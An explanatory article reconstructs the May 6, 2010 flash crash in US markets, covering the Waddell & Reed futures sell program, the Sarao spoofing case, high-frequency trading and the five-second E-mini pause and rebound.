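# The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010: Timeline and Mechanics of the Fall and Rebound

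## The markets involved and a timetable of the afternoon

On the afternoon of Thursday, May 6, 2010, US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then regained that loss almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, reached its low around 2:46 p.m. New York time, nearly 1,000 points below its previous close. Over the next few minutes, some shares traded for a penny. By 3:08, most prices were back near their level before the plunge.

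Two federal agencies investigated the flash crash, as the event soon became known. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Their staffs released preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30. The CFTC lists both on its page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Futures, funds and the order book

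The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large American companies. Traders can't buy the index itself, but they can bet on it in several ways. The busiest in 2010 was the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A futures contract fixes a price now for settlement at a later date. The E-mini settles in cash. The seller pays the buyer $50 for every point the S&P 500 ends above the agreed price, and the buyer pays the seller $50 for every point it ends below. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, the E-mini's price was 1,127.75, so one contract represented about $56,400 worth of shares.

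A speculator had to deposit only $5,625 to take on that exposure, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011), which draws on account-level records of E-mini trades from May 3 to May 6. The number of contracts is unlimited, and a seller need not own any shares. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge instead of selling hundreds of separate holdings. If the market drops, the fund gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares.

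SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500, offers much the same exposure as the E-mini, but its units trade on the stock exchanges like shares. One unit is worth about a tenth of the index, so it takes about 500 to match one E-mini. The futures market was much larger. Between 2:30 and 3:00, E-mini trading was nearly five times SPY trading, with SPY's volume converted into E-mini equivalents, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange, published four days after the crash.

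The E-mini and SPY both trade through order books, which list waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The E-mini has one book because it trades in one place, Chicago. SPY and ordinary shares trade on many exchanges at once, each with its own book. In the Chicago book, the orders with the best price are filled first, and orders at the same price are filled in the order they arrived. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, later published in the *Journal of Finance*, explains that traders can see the quantities waiting at the ten price steps on either side of the last trade, but not who placed the orders. It adds that nobody in the E-mini had a duty to keep offers in the book, so traders who had posted bids could withdraw them.

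Five days after the crash, Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, described the main kinds of order to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). A limit order states a price and trades only at that price or better. A market order has no stated price and trades at once at the best price available, so the customer is almost certain to trade but has no protection against a bad price. A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price falls to a set level, then becomes active, often as a market order to sell. Investors use stop-loss orders to limit their losses, but in a falling market these orders add to the selling. If enough of them sit at successive prices, each batch can push the price down to the trigger of the next.

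To see how a market order moves a price, suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at 1,127.50, 60 at 1,127.25 and 200 at 1,127.00. A market order to sell 150 contracts would sell 100 at 1,127.50 and 50 at 1,127.25, lowering the last price by a quarter of a point, the smallest step the E-mini allows. If buyers wanted only a tenth as many contracts at each price, the same order would sell just 36 contracts at those three prices, and the other 114 could sell only below 1,127.00.

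The depth of an order book is the quantity waiting in it. Depth is one measure of liquidity, a looser term for how easily traders can trade a given amount without moving the price much. It is an imperfect measure because orders may arrive or disappear at any moment.

Futures and shares normally move together because arbitrageurs make money when they don't. If the E-mini falls and the shares in the index have not yet followed, an arbitrageur buys the cheap futures and sells SPY or the shares themselves. This supports the futures price and pushes down share prices, closing the gap except for a small difference due to interest and dividends, which lasts until the contract expires. Investors who think the whole market is overpriced also tend to sell futures first, because that is quicker than selling the shares one by one, so futures prices often move slightly ahead of share prices.

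Futures prices moved before share prices on May 6. Schapiro cautioned that this sequence did not show what caused the moves. An exceptionally large futures order might have caused them, but so might an event in individual shares that led someone to trade futures first.

### The day up to 2:32

The crash came during the Greek debt crisis. Riots over the terms of the rescue by the European Union and the International Monetary Fund had broken out in Athens on May 5, and traders in New York were watching pictures of them. At 8:30 a.m. on May 6, the European Central Bank began a press conference at which it did not discuss buying Greek government bonds. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the price of insurance against a Greek default rose that day from 844.2 to 937.9 basis points. The cost of protecting $100 of Greek debt for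 a year therefore rose from about $8.44 to about $9.38. Soon after 1:00 p.m. the euro began to drop sharply against both the dollar and the yen. A British election and an upcoming US jobs report added to the unease.

Investors moved money into safer assets. Gold rose from roughly $1,180 to $1,210 an ounce by 1:30. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which falls as buyers bid up their price, went from 3.58% the day before to a low of 3.26%. The VIX, an index of the movement in the S&P 500 that option prices imply over the next 30 days, opened at 25.88 and was flat for much of the day. It started to rise around 1:30 and reached 31.71 by 2:30, up 22.5% from the opening.

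Share prices fell gradually at first. The Dow was down about 1.5% at 2:00 and about 2.5% at 2:30. By 2:42 it had lost 3.9%, the source of the phrase "already down about 4%". The CFTC and SEC staffs described the decline up to roughly 2:40 as significant but not extraordinary.

Buyers had meanwhile thinned out. Buy-side depth in the E-mini fell from about $6.0 billion early in the morning to $2.7 billion by 2:30, a loss of 55%, according to the final official report. In SPY it fell from $275 million to $220 million. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities-industry association SIFMA, repeats these figures but gives the SPY decline as 30%, when the two amounts make it 20%. Traders treated the E-mini as the guide to all the other markets, and a large sale there would now push the price further than the same sale would have done early in the morning. At 2:32 a mutual-fund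 company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion.

### Minute by minute

In the timetable below, the E-mini prices timed to the second, and the one at 3:06, come from the 2011 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues. Most of the other levels come from the CFTC and SEC staffs. The Dow levels at 2:42, at 3:00 and about 90 seconds after its low come from Schapiro's (2010) Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The 2:51 level comes from Barr's (2010) report for *Fortune* that evening, *Dow touches 10,000 for first time in three months*. A dash means that these sources give no level for that moment.

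| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Point in the sequence | E-mini | Dow | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Ordinary bad day | 1,143 | 10,712 | 1,145 |
| 2:32:00 | Sell program begins | 1,127.75 | – | – |
| 2:41 | E-mini starts a fall of about 3% in four minutes | – | 10,445.84 (at 2:42) | – |
| 2:45:13 | Last 15 seconds before the pause | – | – | – |
| 2:45:27 | One second before the pause | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | – | – |
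| 2:45:28 | E-mini low; five-second pause begins | 1,056.00 | – | – |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes | 1,056.75 | – | – |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | Lows of the share indices | – | 9,872.57 | 1,065.79 |
| About 2:48 | Some 90 seconds after the Dow's low | – | 10,415.65 | – |
| 2:50 | Rebound under way | 1,096 | 10,232 | – |
| 2:51 | Rebound under way | – | 10,354 | – |
| 2:53 | Rebound under way | 1,118 | – | – |
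| 3:00 | Rebound slows | – | 10,405 | – |
| 3:06 | End of the E-mini's climb | 1,123.75 | – | – |
| 3:08 | Final report's end point | Near its 2:32 level | – | – |
| Close | End of the day | 1,122.50 | 10,520.32 | 1,128.15 |

The E-mini studies give the low as 13:45 because they use Chicago time, which is an hour behind New York. The journal version by Kirilenko and colleagues mistakenly labels 2:32 p.m. as Chicago time, which would put the start of the crash an hour too late.

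### Why the published figures differ

The famous "1,000 points" rounds two different numbers. *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, *Dow Takes a Harrowing 1,010.14-Point Trip* (2010), put the Dow's greatest loss against the previous close at 998.50 points and the distance from the day's high to its low at 1,010.14. CME Group confused the two when it gave the larger number as the fall "for the day". The previous close was 10,868.12, so a loss of 998.50 implies a low of 9,869.62. The official documents and the 2011 E-mini study all give a low of 9,872.57, a loss of 995.55 points or 9.16%. The two lows are less than three points apart, too little to change the history of the afternoon.

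By Schapiro's figures, the Dow had already fallen about 422 points by 2:42, and it fell another 573, or 5.5%, in the next five minutes. News reports at the time attributed the whole day's loss to the plunge. NBC New York reported a drop of nearly 1,000 points in half an hour, and The Washington Times (2010) reported a loss of nearly 10% in 15 minutes. The day's drop was still a record in points at the time, though larger ones have followed, including a fall of almost 1,600 points that CNN Money reported in February 2018.

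The E-mini fell 71.75 points, or 6.4%, from 1,127.75 to 1,056.00, then regained 67.75 points to reach 1,123.75, four points below where it started. The move is usually given as a 5.1% fall in 13 minutes followed by a 6.4% rise in 23, which wrongly implies that the contract ended higher than it began. The 5.1% covers only the drop to 1,070.00 and leaves out the final 14 points, which the contract lost within about a second.

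Those 13 and 23 minutes add up to the 36 minutes often given as the length of the crash. The figure comes from the May 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). It runs from the start of the sell program at 2:32 to 3:08, when, according to the final report, futures prices were nearly back at their starting level. The 2011 version of the paper gives about 30 minutes. The agencies' staffs and Schapiro spoke of about 20 minutes, roughly 2:40 to 3:00, because they were describing the violent part in share prices, not the slower slide before it. Dating the recovery to 2:55 is also defensible, because by 2:53 the E-mini was at 1,118 and had regained 62 of the points it had lost since 2:32.

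The Dow recovered less steadily than the E-mini. It regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, but by 2:50 it had lost about 180 of them, and at 3:00 it was still only around 10,405.

The recovery reversed the sudden drop but not the whole day's decline. The Dow closed at 10,520.32, slightly above its level at 2:42 p.m. but about 348 points, or 3.2%, below the previous day's close. The S&P 500 also ended 3.2% down, and the E-mini settled 3.6% down.

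## The futures sale that began at 2:32 and the dispute over what set off the fall

The seller at 2:32 was a mutual-fund company that owned shares and wanted protection against a further drop. The CFTC and SEC staffs did not name it, but on May 14 Reuters, citing an internal exchange document, identified it as Waddell & Reed of Overland Park, Kansas. The company managed $74 billion, 86% of it in share funds (Barr, 2010, *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*). Its investment chief, Michael Avery, had written that he liked to hedge with futures because they were easy to trade and settled in cash every day.

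### How the sell program worked

A fund with 75,000 contracts to sell can ask a broker to find buyers for large blocks, have its own traders enter orders by hand, or use a program that feeds the sale into the market in small pieces. Waddell & Reed used a program with an unusually simple rule. According to the summary of the final official report, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

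If the market traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute was 9,000. If trading then doubled to 200,000, the target rose to 18,000, no matter how far the price had dropped.

A rule that ties sales to volume can speed up selling even when the market can't absorb more, because volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, as high-frequency firms did that afternoon. Suppose the program sold one contract and other traders resold it ten times within the minute. Volume would rise by 11, and the program would try to sell 9% of that, or almost one more contract, in the next minute. According to the official summary, the program sped up even though long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

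In the 12 months before May 6, there had been only two single-day sell programs of 75,000 or more E-mini contracts, and one of them was Waddell & Reed's. For that earlier sale, its traders entered some orders by hand over the course of the day and used several automated programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the whole sale took about 20 minutes and produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

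Less than half of the sale happened during the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45, an average of about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at around 7,000 a minute, as the price rose.

Selling so fast was expensive. E-minis recovered more slowly than SPY, and at the widest gap they cost over 1% less than the equivalent amount of SPY. The economist Bart Zhou Yueshen, who had studied the seller's trading records, estimated the excess cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Yueshen calls the seller a victim of the crash, though it could also have helped start it.

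### Whether the sale was large enough

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2019) note in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that an early theory blamed a "fat finger", a trader who typed far too large an order by mistake, but that this theory was soon dropped. The final official report treated the Waddell & Reed sale as the trigger. In the staffs' account, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts, along with some long-term buyers and arbitrageurs. When the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, their selling and the program's together drove the price down about 3% in four minutes.

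The report did not blame the sale alone. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", though the sale had shocked an already nervous market.

Waddell & Reed and CME Group defended the sale as a normal hedge that made up only about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, had told a House subcommittee in May that this trader and others had made hedging sales of similar size before. He also noted that the trader kept selling as the price recovered, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to push the market down.

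There is no serious doubt that the sale was a hedge, but the motive has no bearing on how far the sale moved the price. Its 1.3% share of the day's E-mini trading is also a poor guide, because the sale took only 20 minutes and most of the day's trading was by intermediaries who buy and soon sell again. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of E-mini trading reflected demand from investors who meant to keep their positions. The $4.1 billion sale was also larger than the $2.7 billion of buy orders waiting in the order book at 2:30, though new orders kept arriving.

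A better comparison is with net buying and selling while the price was falling. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed an account as a long-horizon seller if its net sales for the day were at least 15% of its trading volume, and defined long-horizon buyers in the same way. An account that traded 1,000 contracts would need net sales of at least 150 to qualify. These labels describe how the accounts traded on May 6, not their reasons for trading.

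| Period (Eastern) | Net sales by long-horizon sellers | Net purchases by long-horizon buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45, the fall | Over 80,000 | About 50,000 |
| 2:45 to 3:08, the rebound | Over 110,000 | Over 110,000 |

During the fall, other traders had to take the remaining 30,000 or so contracts. Most went to a mixed group of accounts that sometimes acted as intermediaries and sometimes built up their own positions. The 16 high-frequency accounts rarely held more than 3,000 contracts combined.

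The program's 35,000 contracts were more than the entire gap and about two-fifths of the long-horizon selling, a much larger share than 1.3%. Prices would not necessarily have held without the program, because the buyers might have behaved differently too. Long-horizon sellers other than Waddell & Reed sold at least 45,000 contracts net in those 13 minutes. On the previous three days, the whole group's net selling in the same 13 minutes had been about a fifteenth of the May 6 figure, or some 5,000 contracts. Even without the program, this selling would have been roughly eight times its usual level.

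Heavy selling does not always push the price down. During the rebound, long-horizon sellers sold more contracts in total than during the fall, including the larger part of the program, but this time long-horizon buyers bought as many as they sold. Before 2:45, the market had too few buyers willing to hold contracts at the prices then on offer.

Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how far a sale of this size should normally move the market. They measured how much each of about 400,000 orders in US shares had moved the price, using orders placed between 2001 and 2005 when large portfolios changed hands, and scaled the results up to the whole market. Their method assumes that trading runs at a faster pace in a busier market. By their estimate, the stock market as a whole runs about 225 times faster than the market in a less liquid single share, so selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like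 selling 5% of the daily volume in such a share for 225 days in a row. This makes the predicted price drop much larger than in conventional models.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Kyle and Obizhaeva report a predicted drop of only 0.61% for the May 6 sale. A conventional estimate gives 0.03%. The E-mini fell 5.12% in the five minutes before the pause. In the 2019 version, they add that sales of this size should occur several times a year, and flash crashes do not. They suggest that large sellers usually take longer. The gap between 0.61% and 5.12% shows that selling 75,000 contracts at an ordinary pace in an ordinary market should not have caused so large a fall. It can't show how much the speed of the sale or the state of the market when it began contributed, because the model leaves out both.

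Nanex, a market data company, challenged the official account on different grounds. It argued that the program never submitted an order that would execute immediately. If so, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, while other traders sold into the bids and pushed the price down. A waiting offer can still put downward pressure on the price by adding to the visible supply, but it does not use up the buy orders in the book.

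The seller's records contradict Nanex. Albert Menkveld and Yueshen obtained them for *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). According to the 2017 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. The program therefore did sell directly into the bids, though less relentlessly than "without regard to price" might suggest. The split doesn't show how many of the contracts sold before 2:45 went through market orders, which would be more informative.

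### Navinder Sarao's orders

In 2015, the US authorities accused another trader of contributing to the crash. Navinder Sarao, who lived in Hounslow, west of London, had for years placed large E-mini orders that he did not intend to trade, a practice called spoofing.

Spoofing works because traders looking at the order book can't tell which offers are meant to be filled. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao's program most often added 600 contracts at each of four prices, from the fourth to the seventh step on the sell side of the book. With the lowest offer at 1,127.75, that would put 2,400 contracts between 1,128.50 and 1,129.25. Everyone could see them, but they wouldn't be filled until buyers had bought everything offered at the three lower prices. Other traders might take the offers as a sign that the price was about to fall, and lower their bids or sell. Sarao could then buy at the lower price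 and cancel the false offers.

Besides spoofing, the CFTC's civil complaint alleged that Sarao's activity on May 6 caused a sudden loss of liquidity and "directly contributed to" the crash, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested that claim in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* by reconstructing the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, down to ten price steps on each side. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders in the hour before the steep fall began at 2:41, especially in the last 30 minutes. The surplus was deep in the book, while the first four steps looked fairly balanced. This fits the description of Sarao's program, but the exchange's data don't include traders' names, so the reconstruction can't separate Sarao's orders from other people's or show exactly when his orders left the book.

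Similar surpluses had appeared on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao's program was also placing sell orders deep in the order book, and no crash had followed. This is evidence that the false orders did not cause the crash by themselves.

To measure the effect, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011, including May 6. For every five-second interval, they calculated the difference between the contracts offered and the contracts bid for at each price step, and tested whether it predicted the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell orders at steps four to seven, the typical size of Sarao's layers, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). With the E-mini at 1,127.75, that is less than a hundredth of its smallest possible price move. The drop before the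 pause was about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times larger.

Even this tiny effect was statistically significant only when the sample included May 6, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be spoofing on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons. A second test, which allowed the order book, trades and prices to influence one another over about two minutes, also gave effects of at most about 0.02 basis points.

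These results make it unlikely that the false orders pushed the price down step by step, but they are weaker evidence against an indirect effect. An average over 34 mostly ordinary days may miss the effect of such orders in a nervous market with few buyers, and a model that assumes a steady relationship can't detect a tipping point. If some firms' programs watched the deeper part of the book and withdrew their bids when they detected so many sell orders, Sarao's orders could have helped thin the market before 2:41. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concede that they can't rule this out. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, he could not have foreseen it.

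They favor the official explanation, which attributes the crash to unsettled markets and the size and manner of the Waddell & Reed sale. In support, they offer a simulation in which large sales in unsettled markets can produce a flash crash without any news. The simulation shows that the official explanation is possible, but it can't establish that this crash happened that way, because the model was built to reproduce a crash.

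The criminal case against Sarao never settled what set off the fall. He faced 22 counts, and on November 9, 2016, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted manipulating the E-mini market from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014 and making at least $12.8 million from it. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* does not mention the flash crash in its account of the plea.

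Prosecutors asked the judge to spare Sarao more prison time because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). On January 28, 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail, followed by a year of home confinement.

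## High-frequency trading, the five-second pause and the rebound in futures

After 2:32, high-frequency traders built up a net position of about 3,300 E-minis, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final official report. They sold aggressively, meaning they sold to buyers already waiting in the order book instead of posting their own offers.

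Two thousand contracts was small compared with the sell program's sales, which averaged four times as many every three minutes during the fall. But firms that had been absorbing some of the selling were now adding to it and competing with the program for the remaining bids. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, about 70 times the reduction in their position.

### The hot potato

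From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the price fell another 1.7%. High-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in those 15 seconds, 49% of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were quickly passing the same contracts to one another.

Suppose a pension fund sells ten contracts to one fast firm, which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. The reported volume is 30 contracts, but the original ten still haven't reached a buyer who wants to keep them. A trader who saw only the volume might think there were plenty of buyers.

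By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting in the order book, less than 1% of the morning's level. Their value had fallen from about $6 billion to $58 million. Just before that, high-frequency traders alone had been trading about 1,800 contracts a second. During the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price alone.

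### How volume could speed up the sell program

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) treats the feedback between trading volume and the sell program's 9% rule as central to the crash.

A simple calculation illustrates how strong the loop could be. It is not a reconstruction of what happened. Let *B* be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and *s* the number the program sells in a given minute. Suppose each of those contracts changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Total volume is then *B* + *ks*, and the 9% rule gives:

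next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *ks*)

Sales settle when one minute's figure equals the next, at 0.09*B* ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*). With *B* at 20,000, the results are:

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Program's sales per minute once settled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| Above about 11.1 | No settled level |

The higher levels take time to reach. With *k* at 10, the program would sell 1,800 contracts in the first minute, 3,420 in the second and about 7,400 in the fifth. If *k* is above 11.1, each contract sold adds more than one contract to the next minute's target, so sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell or the other traders trade differently.

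Nobody has published a figure for *k* on May 6. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated in 2014 that trading during the crash and rebound was about 14 times the size of the sell program. That ratio is not an estimate of *k*, because it includes trades that would have happened anyway and trades that began with other sellers. The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall. That pace doesn't look like a runaway feedback loop, although the program could have sped up late in the fall.

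The hot-potato burst also began late in the decline, at 2:45:13. Because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, the burst would have raised them mainly after the pause, when the price was already rising. The heavy trading between 2:41 and 2:44 is more likely to have sped up the program's selling during the decline.

### What the account records show

The finding that high-frequency traders behaved much as usual depends on which accounts are classed as high-frequency traders. In the 2017 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues first identified intermediaries, using only records from May 3 to 5. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day net position had to average no more than 5% of its volume, so an account that bought 52 contracts and sold 48 would pass, but one that bought 55 and sold 45 would not. Its position during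 the day also had to stay close to its end-of-day level.

The study classified the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. A typical high-frequency account traded about 30 times as often as a typical market maker. Each account kept its label on May 6 even if it behaved differently that day, so the study could test for a change in behavior.

The 2014 version gives the size of each group.

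| Group | Accounts on May 6 | Share of volume, May 3–5 | Share of volume, May 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Long-horizon buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Long-horizon sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Mixed group | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined position stayed within about 4,000 contracts and the market makers' within 1,500. During the fall, long-horizon sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-horizon buyers bought. Absorbing that difference would have required far larger positions than either group normally held.

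Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's buying and selling, second by second, with price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. Outside the crash, according to the 2014 version, high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts when the price rose by one step and sold about as many when it fell by one. Market makers did the opposite, buying about 15 contracts when the price fell by one step.

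During the fall, the high-frequency traders' pattern showed no clear change, but the market makers' pattern changed. The market makers bought only about one contract in the same second as a one-step drop and sold about 11 a second later. They tended to buy again after about four seconds, so the changes roughly cancelled out over 20 seconds. But the price was falling so fast that a delay of a few seconds still meant less support for it.

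The finding of no change in high-frequency traders' response is imprecise. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and the estimated change in their same-second response has a margin of error of about 14 contracts either way. Their usual response could have weakened or strengthened by almost half without the test detecting it.

### Whether high-frequency traders made the fall worse

Fast firms can do damage in an unusual market even when they trade as usual. In an example from the 2014 version, only 100 contracts are left at the best bid, 1,000.00. Fast firms sell into all 100 and immediately post bids for 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point lower and make $1,250. In a calm market this only moves the price a few milliseconds early, but when bids are scarce, it removes the last ones at each price and makes it riskier for slower market makers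 to post new ones.

The records fit this description. From May 3 to 5, high-frequency traders made 34% of all aggressive sales but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. On May 6 the shares were 26% and 39%, so the pattern was weaker. Because these figures cover whole days, they can't show how much of the 13-minute fall this pattern caused.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described high-frequency trading firms' responsibility for the crash. In 2011 they wrote that the firms did not trigger it but that their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility". In 2014 they wrote more pointedly that the firms did not cause the crash but "contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants", where immediacy means the ability to trade at once. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they assign no blame and report only that the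 firms' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell".

The last version still notes that prices fell further while the firms aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts. But it draws no causal conclusions from the link between traders' positions and prices, because each affects the other. The three versions are compatible, since a firm can worsen a fall without changing how it trades. The final wording is the easiest to defend with trading records alone.

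The hot-potato trading may not have caused the fall. As a group, high-frequency traders bought slightly more than they sold in those 15 seconds, so passing contracts among themselves did not supply the net selling. The high volume may have resulted from other buyers leaving. This argument applies less to the firms' sales between 2:41 and 2:44, when they did reduce their position. It also leaves out the indirect effect of volume on sellers who mistook it for liquidity, an error built into the sell program's rule.

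The simulation by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin shows how much the presence of other traders could matter. In it, two fast traders sell into all the bids at the best price whenever the price falls two steps over two periods, then post new orders one step lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. A third trader, representing everyone else, buys and sells at random.

When the third trader took 80% of the turns, none of 100 simulated sessions had a price move of more than 5% within a minute. With 50% of the turns, 53 sessions did, and with 10%, 80 did. Biasing the third trader toward selling, to imitate the sell program, raised the three counts to 2, 68 and 92. The simulations show how a trading rule that does little harm in a busy market can become dangerous when other traders leave. They do not estimate real crash risk, because the fast traders are designed to chase the price.

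### Five seconds without trades

Stop Logic is meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders from driving the price down through a nearly empty order book. It pauses trading if the next trade would take the price outside a set band. For the E-mini, the band was six index points in either direction.

Just before the pause, a cascade of orders took the price from 1,062 to 1,056 within about a second, the full six-point drop the system allowed. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that the next trade would have made the drop 6.5 points, so the system stopped trading at 2:45:28. For the next five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

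The exchange reopened the market at 2:45:33 with an auction, the same procedure that starts each trading day. An auction collects orders and sets a single starting price, instead of matching orders one by one as they arrive. The starting price was 1,056.75, three minimum price increments above the low. The price then moved up and down for a few seconds and began to climb rapidly at 2:45:38.

The sellers kept selling, but long-horizon buyers now matched their net sales of over 110,000 contracts. Balance returned because buying rose from about 3,800 contracts per minute during the fall to 4,800 during the rebound, while selling dropped from about 6,400 to 4,800, even though the sell program itself sped up.

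Long-horizon buyers and the mixed group drove the price up by aggressively accepting sell offers in the order book. About half of the market makers closed their positions and left the market. High-frequency traders kept trading, but they sold about nine contracts when the price rose by one step, whereas they would normally have bought 31.

It is still unclear why long-horizon buyers waited for such low prices. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that some could not tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad economic news. Others might already have bought all they wanted as prices slid, or been unable to hedge new purchases because other markets were disrupted. Testing these explanations would require trading records from all the markets involved, not just the E-mini.

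### Whether the pause caused the rebound

The timing suggests that the pause helped end the crash, since the E-mini stopped falling when trading stopped and began its sustained rise five seconds after trading resumed. The pause also gave slower traders time to enter bids when the order book was almost empty. *Testimony of Andrei Kirilenko* (2014), given to a Senate committee, says that the pause and the auction seemed "to have helped arrest and reverse" the crash, and recommends using such pauses before large gaps open in the order book.

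Stop Logic certainly prevented the next trade from occurring at a price outside the band. The pause may also have brought the buyers back, but that is harder to establish. Prices were 6% lower than 13 minutes earlier, so buyers might have returned anyway, and there is no similar crash without a pause for comparison.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin propose another explanation, based on late reports of SPY trades. Brokers who traded SPY away from the exchanges had 90 seconds to report those trades to the public data feed, and only reports later than that had to be labeled as out of sequence. At about 2:42:45 some reports began to lag. Because SPY was falling, the feed jumped back and forth between the current price and an older, higher one. At 2:46:18 the delay reached 90 seconds and the labels appeared.

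On May 6, the highest and lowest SPY prices reported within a quarter of a second differed by more than 50 cents on 878 occasions, all after the delays began. None of the other 33 days in the sample had more than one such case. Trading programs that could not identify the current price might reasonably have withdrawn their orders and returned when the data were consistent again.

The E-mini began its rapid climb at 2:45:38, 40 seconds before the first labels appeared. This timing doesn't support the statement in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's introduction that the recovery began immediately after the labels. When they look more closely at the data, they find that the market turned up about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, some 30 seconds too early for the labels to have caused it.

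Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also suggest a version that fits the timing better, in which the E-mini pause helped indirectly by leading the late reporters to stop briefly, clearing up the confusion and encouraging fast traders to return. But they call the idea "preliminary and tenuous", and the delays could also have been a symptom of hectic trading. The steep fall began at 2:41, before the reports started to lag, so the delays could have made it worse but did not start it. The final official report likewise concluded that data delays were not the primary factor.

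The pause did not restore the normal connection between futures and shares. Before the pause, buy and sell orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange adjusted about seven or eight milliseconds after a change in the E-mini price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause, and the usual pattern returned only around 2:55. They suggest that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-minis and sold so much SPY during the fall that they had reached their risk limits and could no longer make the trades that would close the price differences.

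Lee, Cheng and Koh argue in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?* that safeguards that stopped or slowed different markets at different times may have made the disruption worse. While the E-mini was paused, SPY and ordinary shares kept trading without a live futures price to follow. The pause can't explain the fall before it began at 2:45:28, and five seconds is short compared with the roughly nine minutes before the normal connection between the markets returned. But the E-mini could recover while trading in other markets remained disorderly.

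## How the fall reached shares, and why some traded at a penny

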